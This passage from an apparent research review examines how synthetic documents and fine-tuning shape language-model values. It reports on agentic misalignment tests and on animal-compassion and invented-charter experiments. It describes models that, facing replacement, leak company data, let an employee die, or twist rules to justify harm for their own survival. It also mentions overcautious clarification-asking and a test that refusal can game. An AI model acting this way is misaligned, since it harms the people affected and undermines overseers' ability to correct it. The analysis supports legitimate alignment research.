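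The experiment only partly tests behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The test's format is far from that of the training conversations, but its subject is much closer. The spec, the documents and the conversations are all about how an AI should face its own replacement, and the model faces replacement in the test. A model that had learned only to be calm about shutdown would do well in these scenarios without having learned anything about the people it might harm. It might do no better than before training if a harmful act served its task and its own survival was not in question. The Decoder reports that the researchers cite as limitations the single kind of misalignment tested and the lack of any test under reinforcement learning.

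### How many conversations the documents replace

To see whether more conversations could make the documents unnecessary, Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents stayed fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents helped at every size, and models that had read them needed far fewer conversations to reach a given misalignment rate:

| Model and type of conversation | Reduction in conversations needed |
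|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | About 40 times |
| Qwen3-32B, without written reasoning | About 60 times |
| Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning | About 10 times |

These ratios measure only the reduction in demonstrations. They leave out the documents, which someone also has to generate and train on, so the total amount of training text may not fall. Needing fewer demonstrations helps most where good ones are hard to produce.

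The advantage shrank as the amount of reasoning training grew. When trained on enough conversations containing written reasoning, Qwen3-32B caught up with the version also trained on the documents, and both came close to zero misconduct. Li and colleagues suggest that the method may add little when a developer already does a lot of reasoning training. The result could equally mean that the test was too easy to distinguish the two models. Each setting was trained only once, so the exact point where the curves cross deserves little weight.

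### A retest of the published models

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) retested two of the Qwen3-32B versions that Li and colleagues had released. They used two kinds of scenario, one in which the model can leak company data and one in which it can let an employee die. They also trained their own version on the conversations with reasoning, without any documents, and tested all the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

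| Version of Qwen3-32B | Leaked data | Let an employee die | Average | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, conversations only | 20.0% | 4.7% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Released, documents then conversations | 0.0% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 56.6% |
| Retrained, conversations only | Under 1% | 5.3% | 2 to 3% | 48.0% |

The first two rows confirm the original ranking, but the whole improvement comes from fewer leaks. The version with documents did slightly worse on the more serious act. The third row weakens the case for the method, because the model retrained without documents also hardly ever leaked data, and its average was lower than that of the released model with documents. De la Fuente and Conmy could not reproduce the high leak rate of the released conversations-only model, so on Qwen3-32B the benefit of the documents may depend on details of the fine-tuning. However, the retrained model's scores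 come from a different session, and small gaps between sessions mean little on this test. One odd model is also unlikely to have produced the entire effect, since Li and colleagues reported averages of 14% against 7% over four training runs. Nobody has retested Qwen2.5-32B, for which the reported gap was much larger.

Both released models became less capable. Qwen3-32B answered about 70% of the GPQA questions correctly before this training. Afterwards it often failed to produce a final answer, and it was less accurate on the questions it did finish. De la Fuente and Conmy trace the loss to training on reasoning written by another model, Claude. When they mixed in about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts, the score recovered to 69% and misconduct stayed at 4%, again without any documents.

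The documents had a clearer advantage once training continued, though the evidence comes from one run. During further fine-tuning on harmless material, the model trained only on conversations lost at most 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the model trained with the documents lost at most 39%.

### Rules, explanations and subrules

These results don't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of rules, because the spec about self-preservation contained both guidance and the argument for it. To separate them, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first states only what each rule requires. The second adds the values and motives behind each rule. The third adds no explanation but divides each rule into many subrules, so that it is as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on documents and conversations for each spec, using the same number of tokens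 for each.

The third spec makes the experiment valuable because, if explanations were compared only with bare rules, any gain could come from the extra detail. Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on explanation, in the hope that a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. The serious argument for using subrules instead is that values are too vague to constrain a model in a new situation, and that a longer list of explicit rules would cover more such situations.

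On overall misalignment in the agentic tests, both additions improved on the bare rules. Explanations had a distinct advantage in one respect, which was how often the models' reasoning reinterpreted a rule to excuse a harmful act:

| Spec | Rule-twisting, Qwen2.5-32B | Rule-twisting, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

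The Decoder gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as an irreversible action and uses a rule against irreversible actions to justify doing harm to prevent it. The wording of such a rule allows this reading. Explaining that the rule exists so that people can correct their mistakes would exclude it, because a model that stops people from replacing it takes away that ability. A subrule could also prevent this reading, but only if its author had anticipated the case.

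The gap in rule-twisting is large for Qwen2.5-32B (12% versus 2%) but only two points for Qwen3-32B, which did little of it to begin with. The measure also depends on sorting the models' written reasoning into categories. A model could stop arguing its way around a rule in writing and still break it, so a low rate of rule-twisting is weaker evidence than a low rate of misconduct.

The comparison also doesn't show which training step caused the difference. In the cheese experiment, the conversations were identical, so the difference had to come from the documents. Here the researchers matched the conversations across specs by length, and those conversations included written reasoning. Some of the explanations may therefore have reached the models through fine-tuning, as they did in Kutasov and colleagues' best results.

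In a smaller experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, text that gave no reason also helped a model generalize. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics answers that ended with a boxed final answer, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed about 10% of those answers. When every training answer also opened with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the share rose to 94.5%. That sentence states a general rule without justifying it, though the researchers call it a reason. An irrelevant opening ("This is one question from a larger set of problems") also raised the share, to 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

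Their test on animal welfare is closer to a comparison of reasons. They fine-tuned one version of a model on advice about subjects such as food, pets and pest control, explicitly based on concern for animals. They fine-tuned another version on the same recommendations, but with ordinary practical reasons instead. The first version showed more concern for animals on new prompts. So with similar recommendations, the kind of reason affected what the model carried over, at least when the reasons came in fine-tuning conversations.

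Later evidence is less favourable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* repeats the comparison using five rules, given with no reason, a purely formal reason or a reason based on a value, and reports little difference in conduct. The value was loyalty to America, which is a strange basis for a rule against helping people cause serious harm. Each version also had only one run of character training. The result weakens the claim that any explanation is better than none, but provides less evidence about explanations that fit their rules.

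### How much of the text concerns consequences

The themes of the published documents for the self-preservation spec give a rough idea of how much of the explanation concerns consequences:

| Theme | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impermanence, non-attachment, endings and self-preservation (four themes) | 6,001 | 45% |
| Human oversight and deference | 2,101 | 16% |
| Epistemic humility | 1,800 | 14% |
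| Ethical character and values | 1,799 | 14% |
| Reasoning that the end justifies the means | 1,500 | 11% |

Only the last theme is mainly about consequences, and it is meant to make the model wary of them. No theme focuses on the people an act would hurt, although individual documents may well describe them.

According to The Decoder, models that had not read the documents often excused harmful acts by appealing to self-preservation or urgency, or by playing down the consequences. Models that had read them accepted their impermanence, recognised their own bias towards self-preservation and deferred to human oversight. They seem to have improved because they distrusted a selfish motive. That helps in a test built around such a motive, but it is different from learning to work out how a leak or a death would affect someone else.

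The cheese documents contain even less of this. The closest they come to describing a consequence is the claim that buying American cheese supports American industry, which they present as an expression of loyalty.

### The same approach in Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, which gives some idea of how well it works for other developers. The team trained the model on documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, then on conversations in which it gives difficult advice. The tests were deliberately unlike the training. In one, Gemini plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, an auditor spends five turns trying to make it abandon a trait. The other two were a test for agentic misalignment and a set of tasks in which the agent could perform better by breaking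 a constraint.

The conversations improved results on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations, but were much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without a positive result, and several attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Here too, early versions could name the intended traits when asked for important values but did not reliably show them in conversation.

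The team's most useful advice is about how to put a reason into a document. Before generating each document, they decided which trait it should show, what Gemini would do because of that trait, and how the reader would learn why. Gemini could explain its reason, an observer could infer it, or the consequences of the action could make it clear. The third option is the closest this line of work comes to text about consequences. The team did not compare it with the other two. They also changed several things at once, so they can't say which change made the documents effective.

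They also suspect that a bare list of traits makes poor source material. If Gemini displays a trait in every document about a situation that calls for it, the model can fit those documents by displaying the trait all the time. Their best list came with explanations of how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow one.

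## Documents that teach compassion, and what later training erases

Li and colleagues' documents on self-preservation contained little about who an act might hurt. The documents in *Alignment midtraining for animals* are closer to text about consequences, because they describe what considerate treatment of animals leads to. Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh, of the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 of these documents and then measured how much of the effect remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

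### Documents in which kindness pays

The researchers filled in a template with random picks from lists of institutions, fields, document types and styles of argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then wrote the text. The template included instructions to use an authoritative tone and "realistic statistics", and to work in the claim that empathy for other species arises by itself in an AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

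Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents associate concern for animals with better results, such as efficiency, innovation and sustainability, and repeat phrases like "optimal outcomes" across many fields. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately left out moral argument, including any instructions to care about animals.

Effects on animals appear in the printed samples, mostly as measurements. According to a memo to city planners, a Singapore garden reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65% and raised pollinator numbers by 30%, which improved crop yields nearby. According to a research abstract, stress hormones in city birds were 40% lower where there were green corridors. A news article about technology companies mentions no animals and claims that attention to welfare makes AI systems perform better. None of these samples describes what someone did to a particular animal and how it affected that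 animal.

These documents describe consequences, but mostly ones that favour the person who acts well. *Moral Stories* has the same problem, since its good acts tend to have happy endings. If a model learns from these documents that kindness brings better results, they give it no reason to be kind when cruelty would work better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh accept that compassion and efficiency must eventually trade off, but argue that many real decisions are poor enough to improve on both counts. That may be true of city planning, but a goal conflict is constructed so that improving on both is impossible.

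### Why animals make a cleaner test

Developers already train models heavily on honesty, violence and dangerous requests, so a change in those areas could come from the added documents, from post-training or from an interaction between the two. Animal welfare gets little attention in pretraining and even less in post-training, so if a model starts to raise it unprompted, the added documents are the likely cause.

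The isolation is imperfect because a model's score also depends on its ability to answer questions. The base version of Llama scored 10% on the researchers' test, and training on 5,000 conversations with no special animal content raised that to between 17% and 20%. A fair control therefore needs the same kind of training on a different subject.

The test, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), had 26 questions at the time. In most, someone asks for practical advice. One person wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. Another plans to spray 1,200 acres of corn against aphids and doesn't mention any other animals. A marine biologist asks whether to take newly discovered creatures called Klyr from a deep-sea vent to a laboratory. A grading model then checks each answer against whichever of 13 yes-or-no criteria apply, such as whether it considers the animals' interests, offers less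 harmful options or admits uncertainty.

The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which also wrote the documents. When the researchers had three models write documents from the same template, training on Gemini's gave a score of 47%, compared with 37% for Grok's and 38% for Claude's. They suggest that Gemini's broad training makes it better at writing such text. The grader may instead give higher scores to answers that resemble its own prose, and nobody has compared its scores with human experts' judgements.

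### What ordinary fine-tuning left

The main comparison was between a model trained on the documents and one trained on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. Both started from a version of Llama that Meta had already post-trained, and were then fine-tuned with supervised learning on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples afterwards | ANIMA score, documents | ANIMA score, questions and answers |
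|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document model did much better in the first row, but it also learned from about 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million, against 0.19 million for the other model). The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of format from the effect of quantity.

The documents still had some effect after 5,000 unrelated examples, although the last row shows that they had lost their lead over the questions and answers, partly because the other model's score had risen. A better comparison is with a model trained on documents about urban density, which came from the same pipeline and concern a subject with similar politics. At that point the animal model scored 55.7%, 11 points above the urban density model's 44.8% but far below its own initial 77%.

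Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) call the effect durable in their title, *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*, but concede in the text that it partly fades. Five thousand examples is also very little compared with the 2.15 million conversations that Tice and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and they still found a lasting effect. In Claude models, the benefit of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they trained on their documents after the model had already become an assistant.

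In a separate experiment, training the base model on documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants raised its ANIMA score more than training it on documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then greatly reduced the model's compassion, while reinforcement learning with a general helpfulness score did not.

### From animals to people

The animal documents also improved answers about people. For example, the researchers asked how to stop a homeless person from begging outside an office, and gave credit to answers that showed concern for that person's situation. The animal model scored higher than the urban density model on these questions before and after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement therefore transferred to a subject the documents did not teach. The Klyr question also tests for transfer, using an invented species.

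The evidence for it is thin, because only five of the questions concern compassion for humans and the models, which had little training as assistants, often produced gibberish. The urban density model gave more actionable advice on ANIMA. The animal model also deferred less to users and was more reluctant to accept changes to its values, whether toward more compassion or less. Brazilek and Tidmarsh read this as a possible loss of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), although a standard corrigibility test showed no change.

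### Helpful conversations against code

Whether ordinary fine-tuning erases compassion may depend on the examples used. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Helpfulness Hurts*, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 compassion documents. One copy got 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general collection of questions, summaries and creative writing, and the other got 5,000 programming examples. The settings were otherwise the same.

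They used an enlarged ANIMA and a second test, Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty (MORU), which the same group developed. Scores on the enlarged ANIMA aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Fine-tuning after the documents | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages | MORU, English | MORU, English, Malay and Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% | Not tested |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
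| Code | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% | 51.2% |

Training on the helpfulness examples lowered the ANIMA score by 24 points in English, while the small rise after training on code could be due to chance. In one question, a farmer considers culling several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness model's answer recommends culling and fencing and gives a budget. The code model's answer also calls culling the most effective immediate measure, but it mentions the difficulty of killing humanely and discusses fertility control and adoption.

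Seawell and colleagues propose that helpfulness examples compete with compassion for the same internal representations, whereas code uses different ones. They did not examine those representations. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that users rarely ask about animals, so a model that learns to give people what they ask for stops bringing animals up. Neither dataset included examples chosen to argue against compassion. Later examples that directly contradict the documents are a separate problem.

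Fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset with known quality problems, seems to have made the helpfulness model worse at answering in general, so part of the drop may not reflect a change in values. ANIMA includes control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't feel. The helpfulness model passed 22% of them, compared with 56% before fine-tuning and 78% for the code model. Two of the 20 answers the researchers inspected from the helpfulness model were also garbled.

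The experiment lacks a control in which a Llama model that never saw the compassion documents is fine-tuned on each dataset. Without it, it is hard to tell whether code training preserves compassion or just produces fuller answers, which score better. The second explanation has some support, because the English MORU score rose by 14 points even though programming examples teach nothing about ethics. Testing a third dataset, such as mathematics, would also show whether code is unusually harmless or Dolly is unusually harmful.

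Reinforcement learning reduced compassion more than supervised fine-tuning did. After only 1,500 prompts, the English ANIMA score was 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with programming prompts. Helpfulness training again lowered the score more than training on code, with a different helpfulness dataset, but this time training on code halved the original score. The helpfulness and programming runs also used different reward models (the models that score each attempt), so the prompts may not explain the gap. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which reinforcement learning reduced compassion only slightly.

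### A gap that shrank on the second run

Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training also harms general moral reasoning, because scores on the English MORU questions were 25.5 points lower after it than after training on code. MORU is narrower than its name suggests. According to Inspect Evals' *MORU*, the test's documentation in a public collection maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, 34 of the 67 questions in each language concern organisms found in the ocean of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Another 16 concern digital minds, and 12 concern the values of AI systems. Only five deal with compassion towards vulnerable people and resistance to power-seeking. MORU also shares many of its grading points with ANIMA.

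A more serious problem is that the English result changed when the researchers ran MORU again in three languages. On the same 67 English questions, the code model's lead fell from 25.5 points to 2.8, which is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the disappearance of the overall gap mainly to Hindi, where the code model did 5.3 points worse than the helpfulness model, partly because it answered in Hindi more often and wrote it badly. But the Hindi results can't explain the drop in English. Until someone does, the claim about general moral reasoning rests on one of two conflicting runs.

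The ANIMA result held up much better. A second run reproduced the English gap at 32 points, and the code model led by about 26 points on 84 questions in other languages, including Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese. All the fine-tuning was in English, so its effects carried over to other languages. Seawell and colleagues infer that the documents had embedded compassion deeply. But the same pattern would appear if fine-tuning on Dolly had damaged the model's answers in every language, and again only a model trained without the documents could distinguish the two explanations.

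### Traits that spread too far

In Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary requests and moral training interfered with each other in a different way. The company's interpretability team taught the model a short list of positive traits rather than one value. These include holding a position when a user merely pushes back, and "appropriate agency", which covers knowing when to ask before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised example conversations for each trait, much as Claude had done for Kutasov and colleagues.

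The traits appeared in the therapy, auditing and agentic tests described earlier, but one also appeared where it didn't belong. Each example of appropriate agency was sensible, but so many showed the model asking for clarification that it began to do so even for "What is 1+1?". The team now uses a model to find and count recurring patterns in batches of training text before training on them.

The animal study did nearly the opposite, repeating phrases on purpose to strengthen an association. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report no comparison with less repetitive documents. The Gemini team also screens out text that praises the model in generic corporate language without enough grounding, and several of the animal documents fit that description fairly well. Removing a pattern doesn't always change conduct, however. When the team removed the examples that opened by validating the user's feelings and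 retrained the model, it opened that way less often but did about as well as before at not confirming a client's delusions. Removing examples that opened with direct agreement or disagreement had a similar result.

Mixing ordinary conversations in with the trait examples helped. Training on the trait examples alone, after ordinary fine-tuning, was more likely to cause strange behaviour and sometimes made the model worse at using tools. A model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it, and a scorer can mistake this for a principled refusal.

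### Advice about animals and bookings that harm them

ANIMA and MORU score what a model writes. The Inspect Evals documentation, *ANIMA*, describes that benchmark as a measure of the quality of moral reasoning. A model can mention a fox's welfare without having to choose between the fox and its own task. High scores therefore show that a model notices animals and can reason about them, but not that it would give anything up for them.

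*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests models' conduct by having them act as travel agents with booking tools. In one scenario, a user asks for something like an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animal welfare. Of the seven options, a bullfight is the closest match and five involve no harm to animals. Across 13 such scenarios, an agent choosing at random would avoid harm 65% of the time. None of the ten leading models tested did better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 19%.

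Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* that these models can explain what is wrong with bullfighting when asked. They add that part of the shortfall may come from trying to meet the request rather than from indifference to animals, since the harmful option was written to fit the request best. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too. When the instructions described a company that values "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the rate of harmless choices rose by 17 to 77 points. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but mostly didn't apply it without a prompt.

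Nobody has reported how the compassion-trained models behave in this test. Seawell and colleagues consider an 8-billion-parameter Llama unsuitable because the task requires tools and several steps of reasoning. The model could get a perfect score by failing to book anything, since declining to buy counts as avoiding harm. The agent also gives up little by acting well. It passes up the best match for a customer, whereas in the agentic misalignment tests it must accept its own replacement.

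The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the scenarios, they avoided an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare, as measured by searches, news and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total volume of criticism predicted their choices less well. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the composition of the training text matters, though they could not inspect that text. If they are right, a few thousand documents about animals in general might do little to change how models respond to a customer who wants to see Orlando, because the existing text about Orlando is mostly about enjoying a visit.

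## When later examples are ambiguous or contradict the documents

The ordinary conversations that weakened compassion in Llama contained no arguments against it. A developer's later examples can also fit several motives equally well, or favour the motive that the documents oppose. Baines and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, tested both situations in an invented world of trading ships, using open models with up to 110 billion parameters.

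### Two ways to choose a crew

In this world, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews that bid for them. The payment for each run is fixed, so a clerk who wants the most profit picks the crew with the lowest total quote. A clerk who follows the charter ignores price and applies these rules instead:

1. A crew qualifies if its skill is at least equal to the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs this week, and it has any specialty the run requires.
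2. Among the crews that qualify, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals this quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank.

The researchers based the charter loosely on egalitarian principles. In one docket from their fine-tuning data, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days and pays 700 coins. Each quote consists of a mobilisation fee, 15 sailor-days of wages and a supplement for the specialty. All five crews have the specialty and have sailed fewer than three times this week.

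| Crew | Skill | Fee | Daily rate per sailor | Supplement | Total quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 | 20 | 65 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 | 15 | 50 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 | 30 | 100 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 245 | 35 | 45 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 105 | 45 | 110 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, so both clerks choose it. An example like this is ambiguous because it fits either motive.

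Now suppose Kest charges 35 coins a day instead of 20. Its quote rises to 40 + (15 × 35) + 65 = 630 coins. The charter clerk still sends Kest and makes 70 coins, while the profit-seeking clerk sends Uvara for 510 and makes 190. Dockets like this show which motive a model has learned. In the tests, the charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one.

Some of the charter's rules are purely bureaucratic. If Uvara had a skill of 4, it would qualify too, and the two crews would tie on runs this year, waiting time and deferrals. Kest would then get the run because its registry rank is 8 and Uvara's is 27.

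### What 164 examples undid

The researchers trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, some on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and some on neither. The documents imitate workplace paperwork, such as memos, incident reports and audit records. The researchers trained the main model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 47.5 million tokens of these documents, repeated four times for a total of 190 million and mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then trained it as a general assistant, and after that on the task, using 8,192 dockets that were each answered with an assignment and no explanation.

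The table shows the results on dockets where the two motives lead to different crews. Each cell gives the share of choices that followed the charter, then the share that maximised profit. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
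| Neither | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's motive, as in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut the rate at which the model followed the charter from 90% to 13%. Training on far more documents, a billion tokens in total, barely helped, as the rate still fell to 17%. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, the rate fell from 75% to 5%.

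Baines and colleagues write that a few contrary examples reverse the preference in either direction, but their figures show a weaker effect when the examples favour the charter. After those examples, the model with profit documents chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%, but still more often than it followed the charter (38%). The model with neither set of documents followed the charter 77% of the time after the same examples, so the profit documents still had a large effect. The charter documents had much less influence after examples that favoured profit: the model followed the charter 13% of the time with them and 5% without them. GLM leaned towards profit even without any documents, which may be why its preference for profit was harder to weaken. However, Gemma 3 27B showed no comparable resistance in either direction.

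The 164 examples that outweighed 190 million tokens were the only ones that could distinguish the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives. A model that always picked the cheapest crew would therefore get every training example right, while one that followed the charter would get 164 wrong. A further experiment removed this imbalance by making 80% of the examples ambiguous, 10% favourable to the charter and 10% favourable to profit. Neither motive fits all of those examples, so the documents could have determined which one the model followed, yet most of their effect disappeared.

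### Endorsing the charter and following it

The model given the 2% of contrary examples still produced favourable descriptions of the charter. The researchers compared it with the model given only ambiguous examples, using a multiple-choice quiz on the charter's rules, open questions about how to pick a crew, and questions about situations outside the invented world. In one of these situations, a company's fairness policy entitles a supplier to the next order, but another supplier is cheaper.

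The two models were similar in how accurately they answered questions about the charter, how often they recited it, and how likely they were to put a rule before profit in conversation. They differed only in the assignments, where one of them had largely stopped following the charter.

A developer who checked this model by interviewing it would therefore miss the change. Tests of advice, such as ANIMA, could also miss such a change. However, the interviews and the assignments differ in form as well as in what they measure. The interview questions leave room for an explanation, while the dockets ask for a single line, so the model cannot work through the rules in writing.

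The researchers tested different prompts on versions of Gemma 3 27B that had been trained on the charter documents. Telling the models to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, didn't significantly increase charter-following, but writing out the rules in the prompt did.

The contrary examples also made the model more sensitive to price. The researchers set the price of the charter's crew at various multiples of the cheapest quote. Models trained only on ambiguous examples, or only on examples that favoured the charter, followed the charter about as often when doing so became more expensive. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, models followed it much less often as the extra cost rose. A test in which the right choice costs only slightly more could therefore make such a model look much better than it is.

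### Rules that the examples left out

Documents would be most useful for conduct that a developer can't demonstrate. To test this, the researchers left two rules that the documents covered, the limit on weekly runs and the tie-break on deferrals, out of the fine-tuning examples. This time, all the examples favoured the charter.

The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. The other two were harder:

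| Model | Followed the undemonstrated rules, no charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but GLM still broke these rules almost half the time, even though following them was its only task.

Much of that improvement depended on worked cases inside the documents. In one memo, four crews have each made 14 runs this year and waited 18 days, but have four, three, two and one deferrals respectively. A terminal operator picks the crew with the lowest registry rank, and the memo explains why the crew with four deferrals should have had the run. A matching descriptive memo explains the same tie-break and its purpose without working through a case to a decision. When the researchers replaced worked documents with descriptive ones for the two undemonstrated rules, keeping the token count the same, the improvement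 shrank in both models. Baines and colleagues give the reduction as "a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but it is unclear whether those are the shares lost or kept.

Removing the worked cases for every rule gave a clearer result in Gemma 3 12B. After ambiguous examples, the full set of documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but descriptions alone raised it only to 37%.

For moral training text, this favours episodes over general statements. An account of what someone did and who suffered for it is a worked case if it also makes clear what the right choice was. A textbook passage on why honesty matters is closer to the descriptive memo. But the experiment compared only ways of presenting a rule, so it can't show whether adding consequences to an episode would help.

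### An invented programming language

The second setting was Python 4, a fictional version of the Python programming language. Its lines end in two semicolons, its list indices start at one and its functions can't return values. The researchers wrote documents about the language, then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its rules and didn't need four others. The figures below show how often the models applied each set of rules before and after training on 1,024 examples.

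| Model | Demonstrated rules | Undemonstrated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

Fine-tuning made the models worse at rules that the examples didn't cover, even though no example contradicted those rules. One such rule requires AND in capitals, where ordinary Python uses lower case. Part of the decline may come from models reverting to the lower-case form, a strong habit from pretraining. If moral training works similarly, fine-tuning on conversations that cover honesty and privacy but never mention bystanders could weaken what the documents had taught about danger to bystanders.

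The models' success at programming problems hid this decline. They solved more problems during training, including ones whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, but they solved those mostly without using the rules. For instance, they multiplied two matrices with nested lists instead of the language's own operator. Scoring only whether the programs worked would have suggested that the models had learned the rules.

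### Weaker effects under reinforcement learning

The models described so far learned the task by imitating correct answers. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on ambiguous dockets, where following either motive earns the reward. They needed a model that could already reason, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version.

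When this model was trained by imitation, the charter documents gave it a clear advantage. Baines and colleagues put that advantage at 34% in their discussion, but their full results show that the model followed the charter 40% of the time with the documents and 20% without them. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the advantage shrank to 8%, and the model preferred profit with or without the documents. When the model reasoned in writing first, the documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it.

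In that reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The effect was probably weaker because reinforcement learning strengthens whichever successful habits a model already has, and before any training on the task, the version with charter documents chose the profitable crew slightly more often than the one that fit the charter. This comparison is also less controlled than the main one, because the model with charter documents trained on 190 million tokens of them, while the control trained on 50 million tokens of other text.

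The results with Python 4 were similar. After brief imitation training, reinforcement learning with written reasoning made another model more likely to apply the undemonstrated rules, but their use levelled off around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. The rewards here were compatible with the documents, so this was a milder test than rewarding conduct that the documents condemn.

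### Repeating model spec midtraining

Baines and colleagues also repeated two of Li and colleagues' experiments. The first was the cheese experiment, which they ran on six small models to test whether the documents change what a model learns from the conversations or only instil the motive directly.

To separate the two, they measured a trait *T*, such as favouring America, under four combinations of training and calculated:

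(*T* with documents and conversations − *T* with conversations only) − (*T* with documents only − *T* with neither)

A positive result means the documents had a larger effect when the conversations followed them. Of the twelve results (two motives in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to count. Llama, the model in the original experiment, gave +0.16 for patriotism but −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo gave +0.01 and +0.20. The original finding therefore holds for some combinations of model and motive, but not all. The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable.

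The second experiment used the agentic misalignment tests. De la Fuente and Conmy had retested only Qwen3-32B. Baines and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B, for which Li and colleagues had reported the larger benefit, and they confirmed that benefit. In their own training runs, the misalignment rate was 44% after training on conversations alone and 6% when training on the documents came first.

They then replaced some of the conversations with ones whose answers opposed the spec. When 2% of the conversations opposed it, the rate rose to 31% with documents and 65% without. At 20%, the version with documents reached 67%, the same as the model before any of this training. Qwen3-32B didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the conversations opposed the spec.

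Li and colleagues reported that documents made Qwen2.5-32B robust to opposing conversations, but the curve behind that claim started at about 50% misconduct with no opposing conversations, which left little room for an increase. Elsewhere in their paper, misconduct in the same condition was 5%, which matches the retest.

The documents remained more effective here than in the shipping world, still halving misconduct when 2% of the examples opposed them. This is possibly because the opposing examples were conversations about an AI's attitudes, whereas the shipping examples demonstrated the same task as the test. The spec also draws on ideas the model has already learned, such as humility and deference to people.

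### A version with real moral stakes

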